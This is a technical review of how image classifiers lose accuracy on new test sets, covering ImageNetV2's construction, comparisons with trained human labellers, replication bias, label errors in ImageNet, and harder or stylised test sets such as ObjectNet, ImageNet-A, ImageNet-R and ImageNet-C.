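*Accuracy on the Line* tested how general such trends are, using more than 3,000 models and various kinds of image data. For 219 ImageNet models, a straight line on rescaled axes accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. On several smaller image datasets, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an image by its most similar training examples, lay on the same line as modern networks. Training a model for longer, or on more data of the same kind, moved it along this line.

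The original score predicts the new one well even though the two are far apart. Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this. The standard results limit how much the two accuracies can differ, and that limit grows with the distance between the distributions, so they guarantee a close prediction only when the accuracies are nearly equal.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how both things can be true. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a right answer rises with skill minus difficulty. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the accuracy is

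accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Now let the new test set have the same variance and a higher mean. On the axis that undoes Φ (the probit scale, which is much like the logit), every classifier moves down by the same distance. Applied to the scores in the table, a single downward shift of 0.34 reproduces all four new accuracies to within about a point. The drop is how far the whole line lies below equality, and the trend is how neatly the models line up, so one can be large while the other is close to perfect. Much the same happens when a class sits a harder exam: the marks fall, and the order of the students stays roughly as it was.

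Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gives it some support. It found that out-of-distribution sets contained more images of the kind that models confuse with other classes, and that this was a major source of the lost accuracy. But the study's difficulty score came from models, so it doesn't show whether the images are harder for people.

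*Accuracy on the Line* also includes an experiment on the cause of the drop. CIFAR-10 is a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and it has a replication test set, CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues took networks that could already classify these images from training on ImageNet, and tested them on both sets. Because these networks were not trained on CIFAR-10, they could not have learned patterns peculiar to its training images. Their accuracy still fell on the new set, but by less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues infer that training on the original data causes part of the usual drop, and that the rest arises because the new images are harder for current methods, although people do about equally well on both sets.

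### Where the trend breaks

The trend does not always hold. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, and its new test images come from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Miller and colleagues found that models scoring 95% on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. The line also fitted badly when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, accounting for only 44% of the variation.

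On some datasets, a higher score on the original test data even goes with a lower score on the new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the hospitals seen in training and lowered it on the new hospital. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

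Teney and colleagues attribute this to models using shortcuts as well as features that hold everywhere. Suppose cows usually stand on grass in the original photographs and on sand in the new ones. A model that relies more on the grass will score higher on the original photographs and lower on the new ones. Teney and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that adding such a shortcut can reduce the error on the original data and increase it on the new data.

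They also argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of how those studies chose their models. The inverse pattern disappeared from their own results when they kept only the fully retrained versions and plotted all ten networks together. This is a fair criticism of studies that select models by their original score, but it weakens the ImageNetV2 result less, because *Accuracy on the Line* covers a wide range of accuracies. For CIFAR-10, that paper also followed networks throughout training and found them on the line at every stage.

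*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises.

Shortcuts cause similar trouble within a single dataset, where a model's average score can hide its failure on one group of items. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) tested a model on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds usually match the type of bird. The model's average accuracy was 81%, but it got only 34% in one of the groups where the background misleads. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) gave two vision-language models extra training on images with misleading cues. As the share of such images grew, the models improved on them and got worse on images without them. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for predicting a model's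 accuracy on new data and found that they worked on ordinary object categories but failed on groups defined by a strong shortcut.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift determines which pattern appears. They put ImageNetV2 at the mild end, where a better original score reliably means a better new one. They put tests of natural language inference, SNLI's task, at the severe end because the training data are known to contain shortcuts that the new tests remove or reverse. In another team's results, they found an inverse pattern on three such tests and a positive one in question answering, where the shifts were milder. They admit that nobody knows how common inverse patterns are.

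## ImageNet with newly collected photographs

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the tests on new data, because Recht and colleagues tried to change only the photographs in ImageNet. Every neural network they tested still lost at least ten points of top-1 accuracy. A later study found that trained human labelers lost almost nothing on the same photographs, but another traced most of the models' loss to noise in how the new photographs were matched to the originals.

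### Building ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues replicated ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 images. Most papers report scores on these images, and researchers also tune their models on them, so this is where adaptive overfitting would show up. Nearly all of them came from Flickr, whereas the training images came from several search engines, so the original benchmark was never a perfectly random split. The team worked in four steps:

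1. **Search.** They entered each WordNet synonym of a category into Flickr and at first took up to 100 photographs per category, all from the year after July 2012, when the ImageNet team had finished collecting. Searching the original period might have turned up only leftovers or near-copies. They sorted the results by upload date, because Flickr's own relevance ranking may rely on models trained on ImageNet. When a category came up short, they widened the search with extra words, a second year or translated queries. This gave 208,145 candidates.
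2. **Crowdworker selection.** Mechanical Turk workers saw a grid of 48 photographs with the definition of a category and ticked the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. Every grid also contained some original validation images, so the team could measure selection frequencies for old and new photographs with the same workers.
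3. **Matching.** For each category, they sorted the original images into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new photographs in the same proportions. They did this category by category because the categories differ a great deal. Workers ticked most of the African elephants, but they often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails.
4. **Review.** The researchers looked through all 10,000 photographs and replaced any that were wrong, unclear or near-duplicates. At one point about half of the great white sharks were statues or museum models, far more than in the original set, so they swapped some for live sharks. The review took 33 rounds.

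The networks' top-1 accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points, and PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell by six points, to 90%. The winners of the ImageNet competition had top-5 accuracies of 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues equate PNASNet's loss with about five years of progress. The top four models swapped places among themselves in the ranking, while ResNet-152 stayed 21st and AlexNet stayed 64th. The manual review raised the accuracy of the ResNet that Recht and colleagues tracked by about four points, so it did not cause the drop.

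### Overfitting or harder photographs

The steady ranking and the slope of 1.1 were already evidence against adaptive overfitting. As a more direct check, Recht and colleagues set aside five groups of 50,000 training images and, for each group, trained a ResNet-50 on the remaining training images and the validation set. Top-5 accuracy on the held-out groups was between 92.5% and 92.7%. A ResNet-50 trained the usual way scored 92.5% on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2.

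If years of tuning had inflated scores on the validation images, models should have scored lower on the held-out groups. This check is imperfect because researchers also adjust their methods to make training go well, and the training images come from slightly different sources. Still, overfitting to the validation set seems unlikely to have caused an eight-point drop on ImageNetV2 without also lowering scores on the held-out groups.

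The team attributes the models' lower accuracy to the new photographs being slightly harder. To test how much the choice of photographs matters, they made two easier variants of ImageNetV2 from the same candidate pool. One uses ten photographs per category with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and the other uses the ten with the highest selection frequency in each category.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy | Average change in top-5 accuracy |
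|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 categories, yet average top-1 accuracy varies by about 14 points across them. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and models of similar accuracy. Results from the third set alone would suggest that ImageNet models do better on new photographs than on the old ones.

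These results show that models do worse on the photographs that workers tick less often, but not why, or whether people find those photographs harder too.

### Five trained people on both test sets

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year measuring how accurately people label ImageNet images. They first addressed the problem that each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects. In one validation image, a groom and a gown fill the foreground, but the label is "picket fence", which is in the background. Top-5 accuracy, the original remedy, can be too generous. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a model can list all five for any turtle and be marked correct.

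Three members of the team collected the top-1 predictions of 72 models on 40,683 images, about half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2 and its variants. They judged each of the 182,597 distinct predictions right or wrong and found that 18% of the original images had more than one correct label. The median model's multi-label accuracy, which accepts any of these labels, was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy.

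Five people then trained for the test on other validation images, with extra practice on groups they found difficult, such as terriers, monkeys and insects. They wrote a 400-page guide to the differences between categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. For the test, they labelled 1,000 original images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together, and took a median of 26 seconds per image. They could look at the guide and at 100 training images per category. The team then checked the people's answers mixed in with models' answers, so that the reviewers would not favour their own.

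The table gives multi-label accuracy as a percentage, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. AdvProp and FixRes were among the strongest models of the time, and FixRes was also trained on about a billion Instagram photographs.

| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 (81.8–86.4) | 75.7 (73.2–78.7) | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 (91.9–95.0) | 88.3 (86.5–90.6) | 5.3 |
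| FixRes | 95.5 (94.0–96.7) | 89.6 (87.9–91.8) | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 (90.0–93.5) | 91.1 (89.6–93.2) | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 (93.1–96.0) | 93.9 (92.6–95.6) | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 (94.9–97.3) | 96.7 (95.9–98.1) | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 (94.3–96.9) | 94.8 (93.7–96.4) | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 (96.0–98.2) | 96.5 (95.6–97.9) | 0.7 |

FixRes scored higher than two of the five people on the original images but lower than all five on ImageNetV2. The comparison used the same people and models on both sets, and it supports the argument that a model can beat some people on a benchmark and still do worse than them on new images.

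Parts of the reversal are statistically uncertain. FixRes leads person B by 0.8 points on the original images, well within the margin of error, and trails person A by only 1.5 on ImageNetV2. The evidence that FixRes dropped more than the people did is stronger. With 1,000 images in each set, a rough 95% interval for FixRes's drop is 3.6 to 8.2 points, while each person's change is uncertain by about two points in either direction. People may therefore have lost two or three points, but probably fewer than the model did.

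The size of the drop also depends on the metric. ResNet-50 loses 12.8 points of top-1 accuracy on the full test sets but 8.4 points of multi-label accuracy in this sample. About a third of its top-1 drop therefore seems to come from answers that were correct but didn't match the image's single official label.

Measured by multi-label accuracy, the five trained people were 3 to 9 points better than the models of early 2015, when He and colleagues announced that their model had passed human performance. Models matched the best of the five only in 2020.

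#### Objects and dogs

The people's remaining errors were mostly about animals. All five got the same ten images wrong, and these showed nine dogs and a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects. Shankar and colleagues therefore scored the 590 categories of inanimate objects separately:

| Objects only | Original images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FixRes | 95.0% | 89.1% |
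| Five people, lowest to highest | 97.0% to 99.1% | 96.7% to 99.8% |

On objects, the model was less accurate than all five people, even on the original images. Its overall lead over two of them came from the animal categories. Russakovsky and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their annotator six years earlier, but these five people had practised much more and still made most of their errors on animals.

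#### How far five authors can stand for people

All five participants co-wrote the study and knew what it was testing. Four of the study's six authors had also worked on ImageNetV2, so at least three of the participants had helped to make the new test set. Persons A, B and C had seen all the test images during the relabelling, so the team kept them away from the images for six months to limit the effect of memory. Persons D and E had never seen the images, and their accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points, about the same as for A and B. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain why the people's scores held steady.

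The manual review of ImageNetV2 may also have introduced bias. The researchers removed blurred and unclear photographs, which could have made the new set easier for people than a faithful copy would have been. But the review also helped models, raising the ResNet's score by four points.

The five people Shankar and colleagues tested were also unusually well prepared. The paper leaves open whether people with less training would maintain their accuracy equally well, and it warns that even these five did not reach the limit of human performance.

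### Noise in matching the photographs

In the original measurements, workers marked the ImageNetV2 photographs as matching their labels 73% of the time and the old ImageNet photographs 71% of the time, so the new ones should have been slightly easier. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the two sets only seemed to match because just ten or so workers rated each photograph.

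They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone tosses every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads all ten times, matching the rigged coins' record. In further tosses, that coin will land heads only half the time.

Matching new photographs to the originals on noisy selection frequencies fills the new set with photographs that are worse than they appeared. Suppose an original image and a new Flickr image were each ticked by eight out of ten workers. The original comes from a collection that the ImageNet team had already cleaned, so most images in it are clear examples of their category. The Flickr image comes from a raw pool with many poor examples, so it is more likely to be a mediocre photograph that happened to get generous workers. If many more workers judged both, the Flickr image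 would probably have the lower selection frequency.

A simple model shows how the number of workers matters. Let *s* be a photograph's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. Suppose that *s* follows a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution, which leans towards higher values, in the original set. (Beta distributions are a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) If *n* workers judge each photograph, matching produces a mixture:

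new set = *n* / (*n* + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β) / (*n* + α + β) × Flickr distribution

Engstrom and colleagues use α = β = 2 in their illustration. With those values, ten workers give a set that is 10/14 ≈ 71% like the original and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the set is 91% like the original. The match becomes perfect only as the number of workers grows without limit.

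To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph in ImageNetV2 and in part of the original set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team screened its workers, but the order has reversed. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on Recht and colleagues' original data, using five workers per photograph instead of ten. The models' average drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts for noisier measurements.

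They then estimated how models would score if ImageNetV2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original, by giving more weight to the kinds of photograph it had too few of. The original drop was 11.7 points, and three methods gave these corrected figures:

- 5.7 points if the measured frequencies from 40 workers stand in for the true ones
- 4.6 points with the jackknife, a standard method that estimates the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time
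- 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, with a statistical model of the true frequencies

The lowest figure depends on assumptions about the shape of the curves. But even the simplest method halves the drop, though some of the noise that the other two try to remove still affects it. The rest of the drop could come from other differences between the photographs or from adaptive overfitting.

#### Whether the noise explains the steady human scores

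Engstrom and colleagues and Recht and colleagues agree that ImageNetV2 contains harder photographs. The correction changes how the drop should be interpreted. If most of it comes from a flaw in the matching, ImageNetV2 is a less faithful replication than it seemed, and the 11.7-point drop is larger than models would show on photographs chosen exactly as the originals were.

The correction alone doesn't explain why people's scores held steady. The five people labeled photographs from the same flawed test set as the models, so if a low selection frequency meant that a photograph was hard for everyone, their accuracy should have fallen too.

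One likely reason is that a Mechanical Turk worker ticking photographs in a grid of 48 may miss a small or half-hidden object that a trained person, studying one photograph at a time, finds in 26 seconds. Most of the people's errors were also about dog breeds, and a clearer photograph does little for someone who doesn't know the breed. In addition, the correction applies to top-1 accuracy, while the human comparison uses multi-label accuracy. Photographs with several objects may get fewer ticks and also cause more top-1 errors, so multi-label scoring may already account for some of the 8.1 points that the correction removes.

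Results from Shankar and colleagues suggest that the models lose accuracy even on photographs that people don't find difficult. On images that took people a median of at most one minute to label, FixRes's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 92.3%, while all five people scored above 97% on both sets.

So the noise can explain why ImageNetV2 contains more photographs that are hard for models, but not why trained people find those photographs easy. On a better-matched set, the drop in models' accuracy would be smaller, perhaps only a few points, and the gap between models and people would also shrink. To find out by how much, researchers would need to compare people and models on old and new photographs with the same carefully measured selection frequency.

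### Relabelling the original images

Errors in the original labels can raise or lower a model's score, so they affect both sides of the comparison. Several teams have relabelled the validation images, and their estimates of the share with more than one correct label vary widely. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that ReaL, a 2020 relabelling of the full validation set, put the share at 14.9%. ReaL's metric, ReaL accuracy, works like multi-label accuracy.

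Volkov and colleagues found a share of 33.3% in their own relabelling, ReImageNet. Part of the difference comes from how thoroughly the annotators searched for objects. They first tried to label every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide, and later labelled only the objects a person notices immediately.

Seven trained annotators did the work. They studied the categories in related groups, rewrote definitions that didn't fit the photographs, and drew a box around each object. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. This figure, about 6,000 of the 50,000 images, consists of three groups:

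- 2,763 images with one correct label, which differs from the original
- 1,387 images with several correct labels, none of which is the original
- 1,886 images that contain nothing from the list of 1,000 categories

Some of the errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but most people would miss others. For example, the team identified one "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder, a very similar American snake, after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

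Of the 48,114 images that contain a listed object, 43,964 have a correct original label. Because of these errors, someone who named only objects that were in the image could match the original label on at most 91.4% of them. EVA-02, one of the best ImageNet models, matched it on 91.3%.

The effect of the new labels varies greatly by type of model. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column covers the 2,763 images whose only correct label differs from the original.

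| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change in points | Where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5 | 77.6 | +5.1 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | +5.4 | 45.9 |
| SigLIP | Model that matches images to text | 84.9 | 87.9 | +3.0 | 43.7 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 89.8 | 90.5 | +0.7 | 36.3 |
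| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | +0.05 | 35.6 |

The models trained on ImageNet's labels still have the highest scores overall. The new metric accepts several answers for a third of the images, which should raise every model's score, but EVA-02's barely rose. It must have lost about as many points on images with corrected labels as it gained elsewhere.

The published figures give a rough minimum for how often EVA-02 repeated a wrong label. Its answer matched the original label on about 43,940 images. It gave an acceptable answer on about 42,570 of the images whose original label was correct, so those images can account for at most that many matches. The remaining matches, at least 1,370, must come from the 4,150 images that contain a listed object but have a wrong original label. EVA-02 therefore repeated the wrong label on at least about a third of those images.

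Some of these mistakes would be natural, since a sidewinder is easy to confuse with a horned viper. But a model can also learn wrong labels from the training set, which probably contains similar errors because it was built with similar procedures. The model then scores points for repeating those errors, while a person who gives the right answer is marked wrong.

The comparison between types of model has weaknesses. The annotators were not wildlife experts, and they could see suggestions from models while they worked. In a second round of checks, which is still under way, these included suggestions from multimodal language models. The suggestions may have shifted the new labels towards the answers such models give.

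#### Errors in test sets derived from ImageNet

Volkov and colleagues also estimated how many labels are wrong in six later test sets that use ImageNet's categories. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and a larger version of SigLIP gave the same answer. On the original images, this shared answer was wrong by the new labels 4.7% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it disagreed with the set's own label on 11.2% of 6,801 images. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the excess must come from wrong labels:

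(0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 ≈ 436 images

Across the six test sets, the rate of disagreement was 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate on comparable original images. It was highest for ImageNet-A, which is unsurprising given its adversarial filtering. A model that recognizes the object in a mislabeled photograph counts as mistaken, so the filter tends to keep that photograph.

Volkov and colleagues call these estimates lower bounds, but the one for ImageNetV2 may well be too high. If the new photographs are harder for models, the two models will more often be wrong together. The method also accepts several labels for each original image but only one for each ImageNetV2 image. It therefore counts an ImageNetV2 label as wrong whenever both models name a second object that is in the picture.

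Wrong labels can cause a drop in accuracy only if the new set has more of them than the old one. Shankar and colleagues relabelled images from both sets to the same standard, and the models in their study still scored five to eight points lower on the new set.

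## ImageNet classes in odd views, hard photographs, drawings and distorted images

Other test sets keep ImageNet's categories but, unlike ImageNetV2, deliberately change the kind of image. They contain objects photographed from odd angles, photographs selected because a model got them wrong, drawings, or images distorted by computer. Models lose much more accuracy on these images than on ImageNetV2, and in one case accuracy falls by almost 90 points. These drops are also harder to interpret. A test set can be hard because its images were selected for the models' mistakes, because its labels are wrong, or because people find the images hard too.

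### ObjectNet: household objects in random views

Photographs on the web tend to show objects the right way up and in their usual place, so a model can get many answers right by relying on the surroundings. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent this by randomising the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. Mechanical Turk workers photographed the objects indoors with a mobile app. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

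The models scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The photographs were selected without using any model, so they were not picked because models misclassified them. The shift is natural in that nobody edited the photographs, although workers staged the scenes. Some of the models, such as AlexNet, had never come close to the human baseline on ImageNet.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) reports that the human score of about 95% comes from a pilot study in which people named the objects in each scene. That task is easier than the models' because someone who lists everything in view has several chances to mention the labelled object, while top-1 accuracy allows only one answer.

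#### Cropping out the object

Borji's main objection is that ObjectNet mixes up two tasks. Most ImageNet photographs show one object close up. ObjectNet's scenes often contain several, so a model has to work out which object is meant before it can name it. (Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as largely centred and unobstructed, but an object can be in the centre and still have others around it.)

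To separate the tasks, Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 images from the 113 shared categories, then gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was much higher on the boxes than on the whole images. For bananas, it rose from 27% to 70%.

Borji gives two estimates of the overall gain:

- **10 to 15 points**, if one compares his scores on the boxes with the published scores on whole images. This probably understates the gain, because his program also scored lower than the original one on whole images.
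- **20 to 30 points**, if one uses his program for both.

Adding 30 points to the best published ObjectNet scores would still leave them at least 15 points below ImageNet scores. Cropping therefore recovers between a quarter and two-thirds of the original drop, and Borji himself concludes that models still do badly on these photographs.

The box may make the test too easy, because someone who already knew the answer drew it, and people in the pilot study had no such help. A strict comparison would also crop the ImageNet photographs, since cropping might raise models' scores there too. On the other hand, ObjectNet has no multi-label accuracy, so a model gets no credit for naming another object in the scene.

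It is also doubtful that an object's surroundings are mainly a distraction. Borji reports that narrowing the view from the box to the object's exact outline improved accuracy again. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) found the opposite in image retrieval, where a model has to find pictures similar to a given one. With everything except the object masked, ten models kept only 4% to 33% of their performance on the smallest third of objects, and 47% to 98% on the largest third. For example, a search with an isolated toaster returned a remote control. Retrieval and classification are different tasks, and enlarging a cropped object also makes its details easier to see, whereas masking the background does not. Borji's gain may therefore come as much from the larger object as from the removal of clutter.

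Some ObjectNet photographs are hard for people too. Borji shows a fan in motion, a printer in dim light and pet food recognizable only by reading the packet. He also found a few wrong labels. Images that were easy for models also tended to be easy for people. He calls these observations partly anecdotal. He did not measure human accuracy on the boxes, so it is unknown how much human accuracy drops on ObjectNet under the models' rules.

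### ImageNet-A: photographs that a network got wrong

ImageNet-A is the clearest case of a low score built into the selection. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, chose 200 ImageNet categories that a good classifier should not confuse. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is a worse error than mistaking one breed of terrier for another, so they left out categories that differ only slightly. They then worked in four steps:

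1. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, using the labels and tags that users had supplied.
2. Two versions of ResNet-50 classified ten crops of each photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the right category more than 15% confidence, the team discarded the photograph.
3. They limited each kind of confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, to 15 photographs.
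4. Graduate students who had memorised the categories picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

The final set contains 7,500 unaltered photographs. For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. The second step left 8,925 and the third left 1,452, from which the students chose 80, or about one in a thousand of the originals.

Ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on standard ImageNet images of these 200 categories. Their top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-A is far lower:

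| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

The 2% is a model's accuracy only on the photographs left after filtering, not on difficult photographs in general. The team discarded 89% of the dragonfly photographs because the two filtering networks had some success with them.

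DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50 and was not used to select the images, yet it did as badly as a new ResNet-50. The filtering did not guarantee this result, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filtered language items had not reliably fooled weaker models. The result suggests that networks trained on ImageNet share many weaknesses. For example, the team saw classifiers associate wood with nails, snow with shovels and feeders with hummingbirds. Different frames of one video of a swimming alligator were labelled "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

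Changes to training did little to correct these weaknesses. The best of several ways of altering the training images raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%, and pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images raised it to 11.4%. Further training on 80% of ImageNet-A gave no clear improvement on the remaining 20%. Changing the network's design helped more. DeiT, a vision transformer that doesn't use the convolutions found in ResNets, reached 28.2% with ordinary ImageNet training images. That may reflect greater robustness, but a network that differs more from ResNet-50 would be expected to share fewer of its errors anyway.

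Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% right. The students kept only photographs that were clear to them, which raises this estimate, while removing images that were easy for ResNet-50 lowers the models' scores. Both steps widen the gap. ImageNet-A shows that many networks get some photographs wrong that people find easy, but it can't show how common such photographs are.

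### Whether filtering collects wrong labels

Adversarial filtering can collect mislabeled images as well as hard ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, treating ReImageNet's new labels as correct.

Guo tested 66 networks trained on ImageNet's labels and found 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. ReImageNet, a relabelling of the dataset, gives a definite answer for 1,833 of these. By its labels, the original label is wrong for 61% of those 1,833, compared with 11.1% of all validation images. Under ReaL, an older relabelling, the figure for the shared failures is 69%.

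The reason can be put in a short formula. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, *f* the share of images that survive the filter, and *c* the share of the mislabelled images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

θ = π*c* / *f*

With π = 11.1%, *f* = 3.8% and θ = 61%, the share of mislabelled images that all 66 networks failed on, *c*, is about 21%. The same calculation gives about 1.7% for correctly labelled images, or around a twelfth of that rate. When a single ResNet-50 does the filtering, 28% of the remaining images are mislabelled, and this share rises by a factor of about 1.4 each time a stricter rule halves the number of images that remain.

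Many of the remaining correctly labelled images aren't hard in the intended sense either. About 26% of the 1,833 images show several objects from ImageNet's list. Only 11% are correctly labelled and show just one object from the list, which none of the 66 networks could identify.

#### The released ImageNet-A

Most of ImageNet-A's labels appear to be correct. Guo had one annotator check 200 of its images without seeing any model's answer. The annotator could judge the labels of 140 images, and 10% of those labels were wrong (95% interval 5% to 16%). That rate is no higher than ImageNet's overall, but ImageNet's rate for the same 200 categories is lower, at 6.5%.

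The estimated share of wrong labels comes from one person's judgments, and that person missed 4 of 14 known label errors in a separate check. Correcting for such misses raises the estimate to 14%. The 60 undecided images add more uncertainty. The share would be 7% if all of them were correctly labelled and 37% if all were mislabelled. Label errors can't explain the low scores on ImageNet-A, because even with 37% of the labels wrong, a perfect classifier would score 63%, more than twice what DeiT-base achieved.

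Limiting the network to 200 categories and having students review the photographs probably kept the dataset's label errors down. Guo repeated the filtering rule on ImageNet's own validation images and found that 24% of the survivors had wrong labels, compared with the 60% his general trend predicted. The difference came from the limit on categories. With only 200 to choose from, the network correctly classifies many images it would otherwise have put in one of the other 800, so the filter looks strict without being especially good at picking out label errors. The students' review, which Guo's repetition did not include, may have removed many of the remaining errors.

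Other filtered sets have worse labels. ImageNet-Hard kept images that the model CLIP got wrong in each of 324 crops. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those have no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the answers changed the scores less than this error rate suggests. On the images that contain a listed object, the best model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it also lost credit for some wrong answers that had happened to match the original label.

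Images chosen because models misclassify them can be hard even when their labels are right. Guo took the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 networks missed and tested 36 other models on them, which scored 22%. The models scored 44% on the 444 images marked in both relabellings as containing only the labelled category. Poor labels and extra objects had made the full set look harder than it was, but the models still failed on more than half of the clean images.

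#### The same filter on ImageNetV2

Guo also ran the 66 networks on ImageNetV2. All of them failed on the same 726 of its 10,000 images. A separate human relabelling found that 67% of these had a wrong label, compared with the 46% predicted from the trend in the original images.

Mislabelled images may explain part of the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. Those that every network gets wrong make up about 2.3% of the original set (61% of 3.8%) and about 4.9% of the new one (67% of 7.3%). If the two relabellings were equally strict, these images alone would lower every model's accuracy by about 2.6 more points on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, roughly a fifth of the usual 12-point drop. The estimate is rough because different people did the relabelling under different rules, but it fits with the smaller drop that Shankar and colleagues found when they judged both sets by the same standard.

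### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: drawings and other renditions

A person who has seen real lighthouses can recognize one in a cartoon. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch test whether models trained on photographs can do the same. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches of ImageNet's objects. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021) describes ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including cartoons, sculptures, tattoos and toys. These renditions keep an object's shape but change its texture, which matters because models can use texture as a shortcut.

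Both sets count as natural shifts, since their images were not made to test models. The sets' makers chose images for their style, not because models had failed on them, so a drop on these sets is better evidence of a general weakness than a drop on ImageNet-A. However, recognizing a tattoo of a dog is arguably not the task ImageNet was built to test, and failing at it may not matter to someone who only needs a model to sort photographs.

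Training methods make more difference on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-A. Basart reports that combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two ways of altering the training images, cut the error rate on ImageNet-R by more than ten points. Hendrycks and colleagues found that AugMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to only 3.8%. Larger networks also did better on ImageNet-R, while pretraining on more images had mixed effects.

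A laboratory study of distorted images directly compared people and models on sketches from ImageNet-Sketch, and people named the sketches more accurately.

### ImageNet-C: distortions made by computer

ImageNet-C distorts ordinary ImageNet photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each. The images were not chosen using a model, but the shift is constructed, so the size of the drop in accuracy depends partly on how strong the set's makers chose to make each distortion.

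Researchers usually report a score relative to AlexNet. For each kind of distortion,

corruption error = 100 × (the model's error rate) / (AlexNet's error rate)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 kinds of corruption. Lower is better, and a value above 100 means the model did worse than AlexNet. According to Basart, a network trained to resist adversarial attacks does worse than AlexNet on low-contrast images. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the mCE by more than 23 points.

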